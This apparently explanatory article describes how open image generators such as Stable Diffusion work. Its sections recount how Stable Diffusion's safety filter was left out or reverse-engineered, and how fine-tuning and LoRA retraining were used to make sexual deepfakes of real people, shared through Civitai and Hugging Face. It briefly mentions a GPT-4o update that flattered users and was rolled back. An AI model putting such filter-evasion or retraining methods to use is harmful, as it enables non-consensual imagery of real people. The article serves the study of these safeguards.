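# Open image generators: how their safety filters were disabled and their models retrained

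## How open image generators work and where safeguards can sit

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Two systems made the technique widely available in 2022. OpenAI launched DALL-E 2 in April and kept the model on its own servers, so users sent prompts and got pictures back. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August with open weights, meaning it published the trained numbers that make up the model, and anyone could download, run and change them.

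OpenAI and Stability AI both tried to keep their image generators from making sexual content, often labeled NSFW ("not safe for work"). Kamachee, Casper and colleagues write in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) that they know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular people without their consent (non-consensual intimate imagery, or NCII). Researchers did get some NSFW pictures past its safeguards. Retrained versions of Stable Diffusion, however, became effective tools for making NCII, and people also used modified open models to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Open weights are only part of the explanation, because OpenAI had also filtered NSFW pictures out of its training data, while Stability AI had trained on loosely curated pictures from the web.

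### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by the prompt. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. The model uses three parts to turn a prompt such as "a red teapot on a wooden table" into an image.

The text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers that represent the words in their context. According to the model card for *stable diffusion v1 1* from CompVis, the research group behind the design, Stable Diffusion's developers took this encoder from CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions, and did not train it further.

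In Stable Diffusion, the denoising network works on a compressed grid instead of pixels. The grid has 64 by 64 points with four values each, or 16,384 numbers. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each takes 786,432, which is 48 times as many. Generation begins with a grid of random values. At each step, the network receives the current grid, the step number and the encoded prompt, and estimates the noise in the grid. The program subtracts part of that estimate and repeats the process. Cross-attention calculates how much each word in the prompt should affect each region of the grid, so that in "a red teapot on a wooden table", "red" affects the teapot and "wooden" affects the table.

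After the last step, the image decoder expands the grid into a full picture in a single pass. Different random values at the start produce a different teapot. The decoder is one half of an autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress pictures and restore them. The compressing half is needed only for training, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes.

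Training runs the process the other way. The program compresses a captioned picture, adds a known amount of noise, and has the network predict the noise. The quantity to minimise is

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

where ε is the noise, z_t the compressed picture after t steps' worth of it, τ(y) the encoded caption, ε_θ the network's estimate, and E the average over pictures, noise and steps. Nothing beyond these captioned pictures tells the denoising network how a teapot looks. Its ability to draw one is spread over the weights, and there is no entry for "teapot" that a developer could cross out.

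Newer models keep the three parts but change what is inside them. The first Stable Diffusion used a U-Net for denoising, a network that shrinks the grid and then enlarges it again. *The Weight Is Over* (2026) recounts how developers have since moved to transformers, the kind of network also used in language models, and cut the number of steps. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) pairs a transformer with a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model that reads the prompt. MOSI.AI's *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers trained a 5-billion-parameter denoising network from scratch and reused, unchanged, a text encoder from Alibaba's Qwen family and the FLUX.2 autoencoder. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers usually train only the denoising network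 from scratch, and that this network learns to connect text with images. A developer who wants to control what a model can draw therefore has to work mainly on that network.

### What changes when the weights are public

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters the public can download. Most releases leave out the training data and training code, although many people call these models "open source". The weights alone are enough to run and retrain a model.

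A company can release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot recall them once they are published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI language models. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Taking down the download page would make that model harder to get, but existing copies would still work.

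The developer also cannot see what people do with a downloaded model. On a hosted service, it can check who the customers are, look for patterns of abuse and suspend accounts. A downloaded model runs on the user's own machine and sends the developer no record of its use. Kamachee and colleagues therefore call usage terms "effectively unenforceable" for open-weight models. A licence can forbid NCII, but the developer has no way of noticing a breach and cannot cut off the user's access. If the developer releases a fix, only users who choose to install it will have it.

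These properties are also why people want open weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats a list of five properties that other researchers drew up in 2024. Three of them (broader access, easier customisation and the ability to run the model locally) would suit any hospital that wants to keep its data on the premises. The other two are that the developer cannot withdraw access or monitor use. Tse and colleagues also count independent safety research as a benefit, since some of it requires the weights.

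Keeping a model's weights closed does not rule out misuse or retraining. In late December 2025, users of Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, made large numbers of non-consensual sexual images with its image-editing feature. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of their closed models as a service. Unlike the developer of an open model, however, xAI could still change what Grok would do for every user at once.

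### Four places for a safeguard

A developer can put a safeguard in the training data, the weights, a filter around the model, or the terms and hosting that govern access to it. For an open model, the key question is who controls each of these after release.

Training-data filtering removes unwanted pictures before training, so that the model never learns from them. The developer has complete control over this step but no control afterwards. Users cannot switch the filtering off, because it is not part of the model, but with some effort they can collect suitable pictures of the missing subject and train the model on them.

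*The weights.* A developer can also alter the finished model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, which researchers call concept erasure or unlearning. This is far cheaper than retraining the model on cleaner data. After release, however, anyone with a copy can train the concept back in. Tamper resistance measures how much further training a safeguard survives before the blocked ability returns. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard, and that the practical aim is to make the work onerous. Creţu and colleagues' standard for open models is that restoring the unwanted ability should take about as much effort as training a model from scratch.

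An input filter checks the prompt before it reaches the model. An output filter is a separate program that checks the finished picture and blocks it if it appears to contain forbidden content. On a hosted service, the developer runs both the model and the filter, and the user has no access to the filter. When the model is downloaded, the user runs both. The download of CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, for example, has a folder for the safety checker next to the folders for the text encoder, the U-Net and the autoencoder. The model can generate pictures without running the safety checker.

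The developer sets the licence terms but depends on users to obey them. Whoever hosts the model has more control, and that is usually not the developer. Most people get open models from a few distribution sites, such as Hugging Face and Civitai, which also carry versions that users have retrained. A site can refuse or remove a model, making it harder for newcomers to find, but it can't control copies that people have already saved or what other sites accept.

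Kamachee and colleagues describe open image generation as a supply chain in which developers pass models to distribution sites, modifiers retrain them and upload the results, and other people build applications on those. There are few developers and few large sites, but a great many users. This is the main argument for putting safeguards early in the chain, even though none of them is complete. The main argument against is that one careless developer can undermine the others' safeguards, since modifiers need only one suitable model to start from. Kamachee and colleagues reply that making misuse harder still reduces harm, even when it does not fully prevent it. Experiments on models alone cannot settle whether this is true, because it also depends on how people behave.

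### Fine-tuning, LoRA and personalization

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples to change what it produces. It uses the procedure already described, in which the network predicts the noise added to a picture and its weights are adjusted. Fine-tuning takes little computing because the model can already draw light, texture and anatomy, so the new examples need to teach it only what is missing. A botanist might fine-tune a general model on drawings of mosses so that it draws mosses well.

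In its plain form fine-tuning produces a second model as large as the first. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a way around this, at first for language models. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. The weights of a neural network are arranged in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it is and learns a correction in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

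W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is much smaller than d or k. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has 1,000,000 numbers. A correction of rank 8 needs 8,000 numbers for B and 8,000 for A, a total of 16,000, or 1.6 percent of the full matrix. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training changes B.

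The saving depends on the assumption that the change a new task requires is simple, even where the model is not. This assumption held up well in Hu and colleagues' experiments. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, a rank of one or two was enough for matrices whose full rank was 12,288. In one set-up, using rank 4 and correcting only some of the matrices shrank the stored file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A user can add the correction, BA, to the weights, so that the altered model runs as fast as the original, and can later subtract it to swap in another.

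LoRA let people share the results of retraining an image model as a small file. The file needs the model it was made for, but anyone can download that model if its weights are open. One person can therefore do the training and any number of others can use the result. Creţu and colleagues report that training typically takes under an hour on a small graphics processor.

Personalization is fine-tuning a model on a few pictures of one subject so that it can depict that subject in new scenes. The best-known method, *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022), appeared in the same month as Stable Diffusion. It pairs three to five casual photographs of, for example, a particular dog with a phrase of the form "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare string of characters with almost no meaning to the model. Training ties the string to that dog, and the word "dog" lets the model use what it has learned about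 dogs. Users could then ask for the same dog at the Acropolis, in a bucket or getting a haircut.

A model trained on so few pictures may start to draw every dog as this one, or repeat the poses in the photographs. To counter this, Ruiz and colleagues mixed in pictures of ordinary dogs that the model had made before the fine-tuning. They tested DreamBooth on 30 subjects, all objects or pets. When they asked people which pictures were truer to the subject, 68 percent of the answers favoured DreamBooth and 22 percent favoured Textual Inversion, a rival method that does not change the model's weights.

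The technique works on people as well as dogs, which makes it a safety concern. The photographs can be ordinary ones because they only need to provide the person's likeness, and the model generates the rest of the scene.

### Composition

That last step relies on composition, a model's ability to combine concepts that appeared only separately in its training data. A common example is an avocado-shaped chair. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) gives another, a cow jumping over a candlestick. Two captions in the training set contained both "cow" and "candlestick", but neither described such a scene.

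It is hard to be sure what a model trained on web pictures has seen, so Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, used simple shapes that were circles or triangles, red or blue, large or small. They trained a model on four of the eight combinations, and it first learned to reproduce those four. Around the 20th pass through the data, it could also draw combinations that differed from a familiar one in a single property. Around the 40th, it fairly suddenly began to draw small blue triangles, which differed from every training example in at least two properties.

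Okawa and colleagues explain the suddenness with a simple model. Suppose a picture requires n separate abilities, and each training step has a chance p of producing each one. The chance that all are in place after t steps is (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n. If each of three abilities has a 50 percent chance of being in place, the chance of having all three is 12.5 percent; at 90 percent each, it is 73 percent. Steady progress on the separate abilities therefore looks like a sudden jump in the ability to combine them.

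Models can't always combine concepts they have learned, and it is hard to predict which combinations will fail. Stable Diffusion 2.1 could draw lizards in unusual colours, but when Okawa and colleagues asked for coloured pandas, it tended to change the background or the lighting instead. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained small models from scratch on synthetic pictures. When the training set included three quarters of the pairings of four shapes and eight colours, the models got every remaining pairing right. With shapes and numbers of objects, the same coverage gave the correct shape only 10 percent of the time. The models also had difficulty extending the range of a single property. After training on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels, they could draw circles of up to 24 pixels but failed from 27. The pattern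 is that models recombine what they have seen much better than they extend it, though how far this carries over to large models and natural photographs is an open question.

A training-data filter has to remove more than the forbidden pictures. For CSAM, Creţu and colleagues point out that a model trained on pictures of children and on adult sexual content may combine the two without ever having seen an abusive image. The filter therefore has to remove one of the two, which is why the child-safety organisation Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human recommend removing children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. Okawa and colleagues suggest that such a filter need not be perfect, since a model may fail to learn a concept that appears too rarely. In their own simplified experiment, though, the model learned to change an object's colour from about ten examples, while shape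 took more.

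## Stable Diffusion 1: a filter that users could leave out

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, published on 10 August 2022, offered the model's weights to researchers through Hugging Face. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that just over a thousand researchers had access by the following week, and that the model lacked the filters that kept DALL-E 2 from drawing public figures. The weights became available to everyone on 22 August. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) notes that the developers had added an output filter to the code only three days earlier.

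Some people may have had the model before the filter existed. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* describes a reported leak on the message board 4chan, where users made sexual deepfakes of celebrities with the model before its release. The entry is dated 17 August, two days before the filter was added, but it relies on a single news report.

The model needed less than 10 gigabytes of graphics memory and made a picture in a few seconds on a consumer graphics card. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, said that what set Stable Diffusion apart from earlier image generators was that it could run on fairly cheap home hardware.

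Robin Rombach of LMU Munich and Patrick Esser of the company Runway led the work on Stable Diffusion 1, and Stability AI supplied the computing cluster and made the announcements. Stability AI later said that CompVis, the Munich group, had released version 1.0 and that Runway had released version 1.5.

### The licence

The weights came with CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* licence (2022), which gives users a perpetual and irrevocable right to copy, change and share the model, and names fine-tuning as a permitted use. Users must accept a list of banned uses and pass the same bans on to anyone who gets the model or a modified version from them. The list covers anything illegal, exploiting or harming minors, and defaming or harassing others, but does not name sexual or violent images as such. The misuses listed in the model card, the information sheet published with the weights, also include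 gore, impersonation without consent, and sexual content shown to people who have not agreed to see it.

The licence does not mention the safety filter, so users could leave it out without breaking the licence's terms. One clause reserves the developers' right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but they had no practical way to do so once a user had downloaded the model.

### DALL-E 2 as a hosted service

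OpenAI applied several controls before a DALL-E 2 user saw a picture, and more afterwards. The first was filtering the training data. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how OpenAI trained classifiers to find sexual and violent pictures and set them to catch nearly all of these, even if that meant discarding many harmless ones. The classifiers removed about 5 percent of the dataset, and most of the removed pictures did not break OpenAI's rules. OpenAI accepted the loss because teaching a model something later is much easier than making it forget.

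As a side effect, the filtering removed more pictures of women than of men. The word "woman" became 14 percent less frequent in the captions, and "man" became 6 percent less frequent. OpenAI largely corrected this by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training.

The other controls applied to the service itself. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*, the company checked prompts and uploaded pictures against its content policy, and used both software and staff to watch for misuse. It also rejected uploads with realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures, according to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. It admitted people gradually, up to 1,000 a week from May 2022.

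By 18 May, DALL·E 2 users had made more than 3 million pictures. Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reports that OpenAI flagged less than 0.05 percent of the pictures that users downloaded or shared publicly. Reviewers confirmed about 30 percent of the flagged pictures as violations, or fewer than 15 in every 100,000 downloaded or shared, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts behind them. This is weak evidence of how well the filters worked, because it leaves out any violations that OpenAI missed and the early users were a small, selected group. It does show that OpenAI could review what people made and act on it, whereas nobody could compile such a figure for Stable Diffusion.

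OpenAI could also end the service. Its *Deprecation Reminder* gave 12 May 2026 as the shutdown date for DALL-E 2, and its developer page *DALL·E 2* now lists the model as shut down.

### How the filter worked

Stable Diffusion's filter used CLIP, the network that also supplied the model's text encoder. CLIP has a second encoder for pictures, and it produces similar lists of numbers, called embeddings, for a picture and its caption. The filter turned the finished picture into an embedding of 768 numbers and compared it with the fixed embeddings of 17 words or short phrases for things the developers wanted to block.

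The measure of comparison was cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u is the embedding of the picture and v is the embedding of the concept. The result is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Each concept had its own threshold, and Rando and colleagues list values from 0.18 to 0.22. CLIP's picture and text embeddings are rarely very close even when a caption fits well, so scores this low can still indicate a match. If a picture's score for any of the 17 concepts exceeded the threshold, the program replaced the picture with a black image and suggested trying another prompt or random start.

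The filter also had three "special care" concepts, which all stood for depictions of children. A match with one of these did not block the picture. It made the filter stricter about the other 17. The code that Boykis quotes in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* calculates a score for each concept:

score = similarity − threshold + a

The adjustment a is normally 0 and rises to 0.01 after a special-care match. Any positive score among the 17 blocks the picture.

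Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone generates a picture of a family picnic on a beach. Its similarity is 0.150 to one blocked concept and 0.184 to another, both with a threshold of 0.19, and it is well below the threshold for the other 15. Subtracting the threshold gives scores of −0.040 and −0.006 for the two concepts, so the picture would pass. But the picture includes a child, and its similarity to one special-care concept is 0.21, above the threshold of 0.20. The filter therefore adds 0.01 to the two scores, raising them to −0.030 and 0.004. Because the second is now positive, the user gets a black image. The developers chose to accept more mistakes of this kind so that the filter would miss fewer sexual images of children.

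### What it blocked and what it let through

The developers published the 17 embeddings without the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the words much as one might guess a weak password, by running long lists of English words through the same public encoder and looking for matching embeddings. This took about a minute on a graphics processor that is cheap to rent. They recovered 15 of the 17 exactly and came close on the other two. After publishing, they learned that LAION, the non-profit that assembled the training dataset, had the plain list in an unlinked online repository. The list confirmed that their method had worked.

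All 17 concepts were sexual, so the filter had nothing to compare a violent picture with, and Rando and colleagues found that it let violence and gore through. This included violence against children, because the special-care step could only tighten thresholds for sexual content. The filter also did not stop users from making realistic pictures of real people. Rando and colleagues also got sexual pictures past the filter while it was running.

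The filter also blocked harmless pictures. Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts, although the pictures were not explicit. When they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none of the results, so the swimsuit was evidently not the cause. CLIP places pictures of Trump close to the concept "nsfw", and the filter inherited that association. Fifteen attempts are too few to estimate an error rate, which the researchers did not set out to measure, but the contrast with the other four subjects is hard to attribute to chance. The filter blocked a picture for Boykis when she was trying to generate dolphins.

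Other black images are harder to interpret. A researcher told CVPR Daily, a magazine for a computer vision conference, that the prompt "Asian woman" could unexpectedly produce a blocked picture. The filter may have been wrong about a harmless picture, or the model may have drawn a nude that nobody had asked for, and a user who sees only a black square cannot tell which. In its account of DALL-E 2's training data, OpenAI had warned that a model trained on unfiltered pictures might return explicit ones even for innocent prompts.

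In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski (2023) used other classifiers to count inappropriate images because Stable Diffusion's filter raised too many false alarms, but still considered the filter suitable for warning users and hiding images.

### Why a better filter would not have been enough

Users who ran the model on their own machines could leave the filter out. Doing so required no training, no examples and no knowledge of the 17 concepts, and it did not reduce the quality of the images. A longer list of concepts would have caught violence, and better thresholds would have stopped the filter from blocking images of dolphins, but users could have left out even a filter that made no mistakes.

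Stability AI controlled what people did on its own service but left them to decide what they did with the model elsewhere. The company wrote in *Stable Diffusion Public Release* that the filter was "included by default" to remove pictures the user might not want, and that users could readily adjust it. A columnist in the Taipei Times (2022) reported the company's statement that users could also remove it entirely. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder and chief executive, had told users on the chat platform Discord that anyone who wanted to make NSFW or offensive pictures should "make it on your own GPUs [graphics processors] when the model is released".

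That approach can work when the user is the person at risk, because they have every reason to keep the filter on, but it fails when someone else is. Only the user controls the filter, so a user who wants to make a sexual picture of an acquaintance can switch it off.

Rando and colleagues argued that developers should deal with safety while designing a model. They thought removing sexual pictures from the training data would probably do much more than any output filter, but they did not test this.

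### The argument over secrecy

The developers gave two reasons for hiding the list of concepts. Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a change to the model card, says they hid it "to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter". When Rando and colleagues shared their findings, the developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect and said they had hidden the words to spare users explicit content.

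The first reason for secrecy was weak from the start. Anyone running the model at home could remove the filter without knowing what it looked for. Secrecy might have helped a website that ran the filter on its own server, where visitors could not remove it. But recovering the list takes about a minute of computing, so keeping it secret offers such a website little protection.

Rando and colleagues accepted the second reason as valid but thought the drawbacks of secrecy outweighed it. App builders could not tell from the documentation that the filter ignored violence, so they had no reason to add their own check. A hidden list could also conceal political censorship, and Rando and colleagues had the same worry about OpenAI, which had not published the exact concepts it blocked in DALL-E 2. They cited a long-standing principle of computer security that a system should stay secure even when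 everyone knows how it works. They wanted developers to document their filters, keep a public record of known failures and name a contact for people who find new ones.

When natolambert put the new model card text up for comment in *Add safety module functionality to readme*, one reader asked whether it could at least give broad hints of what the filter detected besides nudity. A line saying "sexual content only; does not check for violence" would have been an easy compromise, telling app builders what they needed to know without showing explicit words.

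### What a default filter is still good for

Stable Diffusion's default filter was useful to some users even though they could turn it off, because most people keep the settings they are given. Early users ranged from children to professional artists, and without a filter some of them would have come across explicit pictures by accident.

A company that builds an app on the model and runs it on its own server gains more from the filter, since its customers cannot remove it. Rando and colleagues still judged the filter unsuitable for applications with high safety standards because of the gaps in its coverage.

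### Reactions in Washington

In September 2022 Anna Eshoo, a Democratic US representative from California, wrote to the National Security Advisor and the head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy about Stable Diffusion. In the letter, reproduced by Vote Smart, she called the model's release unsafe and urged them to use any powers they had, including export controls, against similar releases. She pointed to pictures of violently beaten Asian women and to pornography on 4chan, some of it depicting real people. She thought users had probably also made sexual images of minors, but said the extent could not be known because the model was open.

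Eshoo wrote that Stability AI "took no discernable steps" to prevent misuse before the release. That was too strong, and she mentioned the filter later in the letter. But she was right that users could easily get around it because they had the code. The filter also did not check for violence, so even when it was on, it could not catch some of her examples.

Congresswoman Eshoo supported wider access to AI and compared the technology to nuclear materials, which can produce energy or weapons. In October, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022) criticised her letter as a call to restrict open models. Later that month, she announced a second letter to the same two offices, about AI and biosecurity, according to DataGuidance's *Congresswoman Eshoo sends letter to the NSA and OSTP*. Export controls could have affected only later models, because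 users already had copies of Stable Diffusion on their computers.

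## Community retraining and the sites that share it

Disabling the filter let users generate anything Stable Diffusion could already draw, but many wanted more. The model had learned celebrities' faces from web pictures, but it could not draw someone like a user's neighbour. Kamachee and colleagues write that people who made NCII with it at first mostly depicted celebrities. Retraining removed that limit, and most users did not have to learn how to do it because websites shared retrained models.

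### How one person's training serves thousands

A botanist can upload a LoRA for drawing mosses to a hosting site, and a programmer can then put it and its base model behind a web page. Visitors to the page can generate images without a graphics card or the skill to train a model. Models that undress people in photographs reach teenagers with phones in the same way.

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, measured this supply chain across eight hosting sites. By May 2026 they had found 23,947 image models, counting versions and copies separately, whose descriptions advertised something that at least one of the sites bans or restricts. About 95 percent were LoRAs. Of the models that named their base model, 79 percent came from three families, two of which were retrained versions of SDXL, a later Stability AI model. Many volunteers therefore start from a model that someone else has already retrained.

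Wang and colleagues also tested 170 of the retrained models against 18 base models, using a vision-language model to score the pictures for harmfulness from 1 to 5. On prompts that matched what a retrained model advertised, the average score was 3.07 for the base models and 3.42 for the retrained ones. This modest gain suggests that the base models could already draw much of what the prompts asked for. The test did not measure whether a model captured a particular person's likeness, which base models usually can't do.

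Soon after Stable Diffusion's release, communities made tools for people with no technical background: simple interfaces, ready-made workflows and models retrained on sexual pictures. Kamachee and colleagues describe these tools, citing a 2026 study by Mink, Qin and Redmiles of people who make sexual content with AI.

One of these communities, Unstable Diffusion, used Stable Diffusion to make pornography. In late 2022 it tried to raise money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter for further training, but Kickstarter suspended the campaign that December. The group lost a source of funds, but the suspension did not affect files that people already had. Kamachee and colleagues note that in 2023 the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, reported that the code-sharing site GitHub was hosting Unstable Diffusion's software.

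Most of the sharing moved to Civitai and Hugging Face. Civitai opened in November 2022 and specialises in image models. By November 2024 it had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026, *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*). It also runs a generator on its own servers, and users can spend its virtual currency, Buzz, on pictures and tips. Hugging Face hosts AI models of every kind and had more than 2.9 million by July 2026. Its Spaces feature lets visitors run a model in a web browser without installing anything.

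Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, collected every model on Civitai that carried the site's tag for celebrities, up to December 2024. They found 34,439 models, uploaded by 2,804 people. Other users had downloaded them 14.9 million times, an average of about 5,300 downloads per uploader. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since a user may never run a downloaded model or may make thousands of pictures with it.

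Many people never visit a hosting site. Wang and colleagues found two companies that charge per image generated and offered 3,930 of the models the researchers had collected. Other people use "nudify" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026) summarises a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which found that YouTube and X had sent more than 5.7 million users to such apps between December 2025 and March 2026. Some of these apps may run on technology other than open image generators. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) describes an exchange on the message board 4chan where people request images anonymously and no rule limits the targets to public figures.

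### Adult content, real people and the overlap

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) requires both a real person's likeness and sexual content, and the two can come from separate models. Most of the sexual material on these sites is not NCII. Explicit pictures of invented adults are lawful in many countries, and a model of a real actor can be used to make non-sexual images. A moderator who looks at either model alone may therefore find nothing to remove. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, pointed out that Civitai made it easy to combine such models even though its rules forbade the resulting images.

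Lawful models can also be made without consent. Gorwa and Veale cite an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found pornographic models on Civitai trained on pictures taken from Reddit without permission. Amateurs had posted some of these pictures themselves.

Studies of the sites count different kinds of content, so their totals should be compared with care. Wei and colleagues (2024) made the first large survey of Civitai, covering 87,000 models and 2 million images. Ghosh and colleagues summarise it as finding that people who made abusive content often became more prominent on the site. Wang and colleagues' 23,947 models include lawful pornography and many copyrighted cartoon characters. About 76 percent offered sexual content, 38 percent infringed intellectual property, and only 935, or 4 percent, depicted real people. The categories overlap, and the researchers assigned them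 using a language model that classified each model's description with about 90 percent accuracy.

Hawkins and colleagues studied models of real people, whether or not the models were sexual. About 15 percent of the celebrity models had a tag suggesting sexual use, but well under 1 percent had an explicit one. The tags are weak evidence of what users did with the models, because Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people and uploaders had reason to be discreet. The researchers did not generate any pictures, for ethical reasons.

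In a second sample, Hawkins and colleagues checked 15,349 of the more popular retrained models on Civitai and Hugging Face by hand. They judged that 2,083 were meant to depict a real person, and 96 percent of those depicted women. Of the 100 most downloaded celebrity models on Civitai, 97 depicted a woman, one depicted a man, and two depicted mixed groups. This imbalance suggests that curiosity about famous people was not the main reason for making these models, since it would probably have led to far more models of male actors, athletes and politicians.

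"Celebrity" was also used loosely. More than 1,000 of the tagged models had labels linking the person to Instagram, and at least one of these people had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Many uploaders said they had needed only a couple of dozen photographs to train a model, and many private people have that many online.

Civitai's rules at the time prohibited showing real people in any suggestive context, but Hawkins and colleagues found that in practice this applied only to the pictures on the site. A model of a real person could stay if its example pictures were decent, even if its description said that its maker had trained it on explicit material. Hugging Face's written policy was stricter, since it prohibited any content published without the consent of the people in it, but Hawkins and colleagues found 197 models of real people there, none of which mentioned consent.

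In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) argue that gaps in the rules are only part of the problem, and that Civitai's design and community norms can also make the site more tolerant of abuse and less welcoming to some users. Wei and colleagues' finding about prominence fits this argument, because ranking models by popularity rewards whatever the site's most active users want.

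### Paid requests

From October 2023, Civitai users could pay someone else to train a model for them. They posted a "bounty", a public request with a reward in Buzz, and others competed to fulfil it. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties posted up to January 2025, about 84 percent of which had ended with an award.

Most requesters asked for a LoRA, which they could keep using, rather than finished images (2,984 cases versus 1,475).

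Ghosh and colleagues classed 48 percent of the bounties as NSFW, and by September 2024 such bounties made up more than half of each week's requests. Only 323 bounties, about 7 percent, involved a real person. Of these, 289 targeted women and 31 targeted men. Just 24 requests were both sexual and about a real person, but the true number is probably higher because the language model that helped sort the bounties would not process explicit pictures and had only the titles and descriptions of NSFW requests to work from. Someone who requested a harmless LoRA of an actress could also use it later to make sexual images.

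Civitai put a notice on some requests, or bounties, for depictions of real people, saying it allowed only work-safe pictures of them. The notice appeared on 256 of the 299 non-sexual requests but only 14 of the 24 sexual ones, even though the sexual requests were the ones that broke the rule. Civitai banned all bounties for real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues still found some on the site when they wrote up their study.

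Consent was just as hard to check. In three cases the requester claimed to be the person in the pictures. In a fourth, other users questioned the request, and the requester replied that the woman was his wife. She took no part in the conversation. Nobody on the site could verify these claims.

The payments were small. Sexual bounties paid $6.00 on average and other bounties $5.30, not counting private payments. Hawkins and colleagues found that celebrity models had earned their makers about $1,500 in tips, or roughly four cents per model. Half of the uploaders had shared only one such model, though one user had uploaded 975. Most of these people were evidently not doing it for Civitai's rewards. The phrase "Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation" in the title of Mink, Qin and Redmiles' study points to curiosity as one motive.

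A minority of uploaders run a business, mostly away from the hosting sites. Wang and colleagues traced one group of 668 models, mainly for generating pornography and copyrighted characters, to a shared order form and a list of 914 completed commissions. Other uploaders gave away a light version of a model and sold the full version on a subscription site. Because each free model also serves as an advertisement, they have a reason to upload to as many hosts as possible.

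### Payment companies and the ban of May 2025

Journalists had been reporting on abuse at Civitai since 2023, and the site had made some changes in response. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes one of them, a safeguard against pictures of children that turned on automatically whenever a prompt had a mature theme. It worked only on the site's own generator, not on downloaded models.

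Civitai made larger changes when payment companies threatened its income. In April 2025 the site banned several kinds of extreme adult content, stopped people from earning money with content depicting real people, and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Its card processor was not satisfied and cut the site off from 23 May.

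Civitai then banned all models and images of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site gave new laws in the United States and Europe as part of the reason. Civitai also wrote, in an announcement quoted by 404 Media, that the change was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and that it had to finish the change that week. Uploaders kept access to their own files for a short time before the site removed them.

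Pressure from payment companies worked faster than years of criticism, but a card company worried about its reputation has little reason to distinguish between nonconsensual intimate imagery and lawful pornography. Tensor.Art, a rival site, "temporarily" restricted both pornographic models and models of celebrities under the same kind of pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

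Stability AI also tightened its terms that summer, and from 31 July 2025 it prohibited using its models for sexually explicit content. In *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), Civitai announced that it would remove Stability AI's core models from its generator to comply. The new terms mattered to Civitai because it was a business running the models publicly.

### Where the models went

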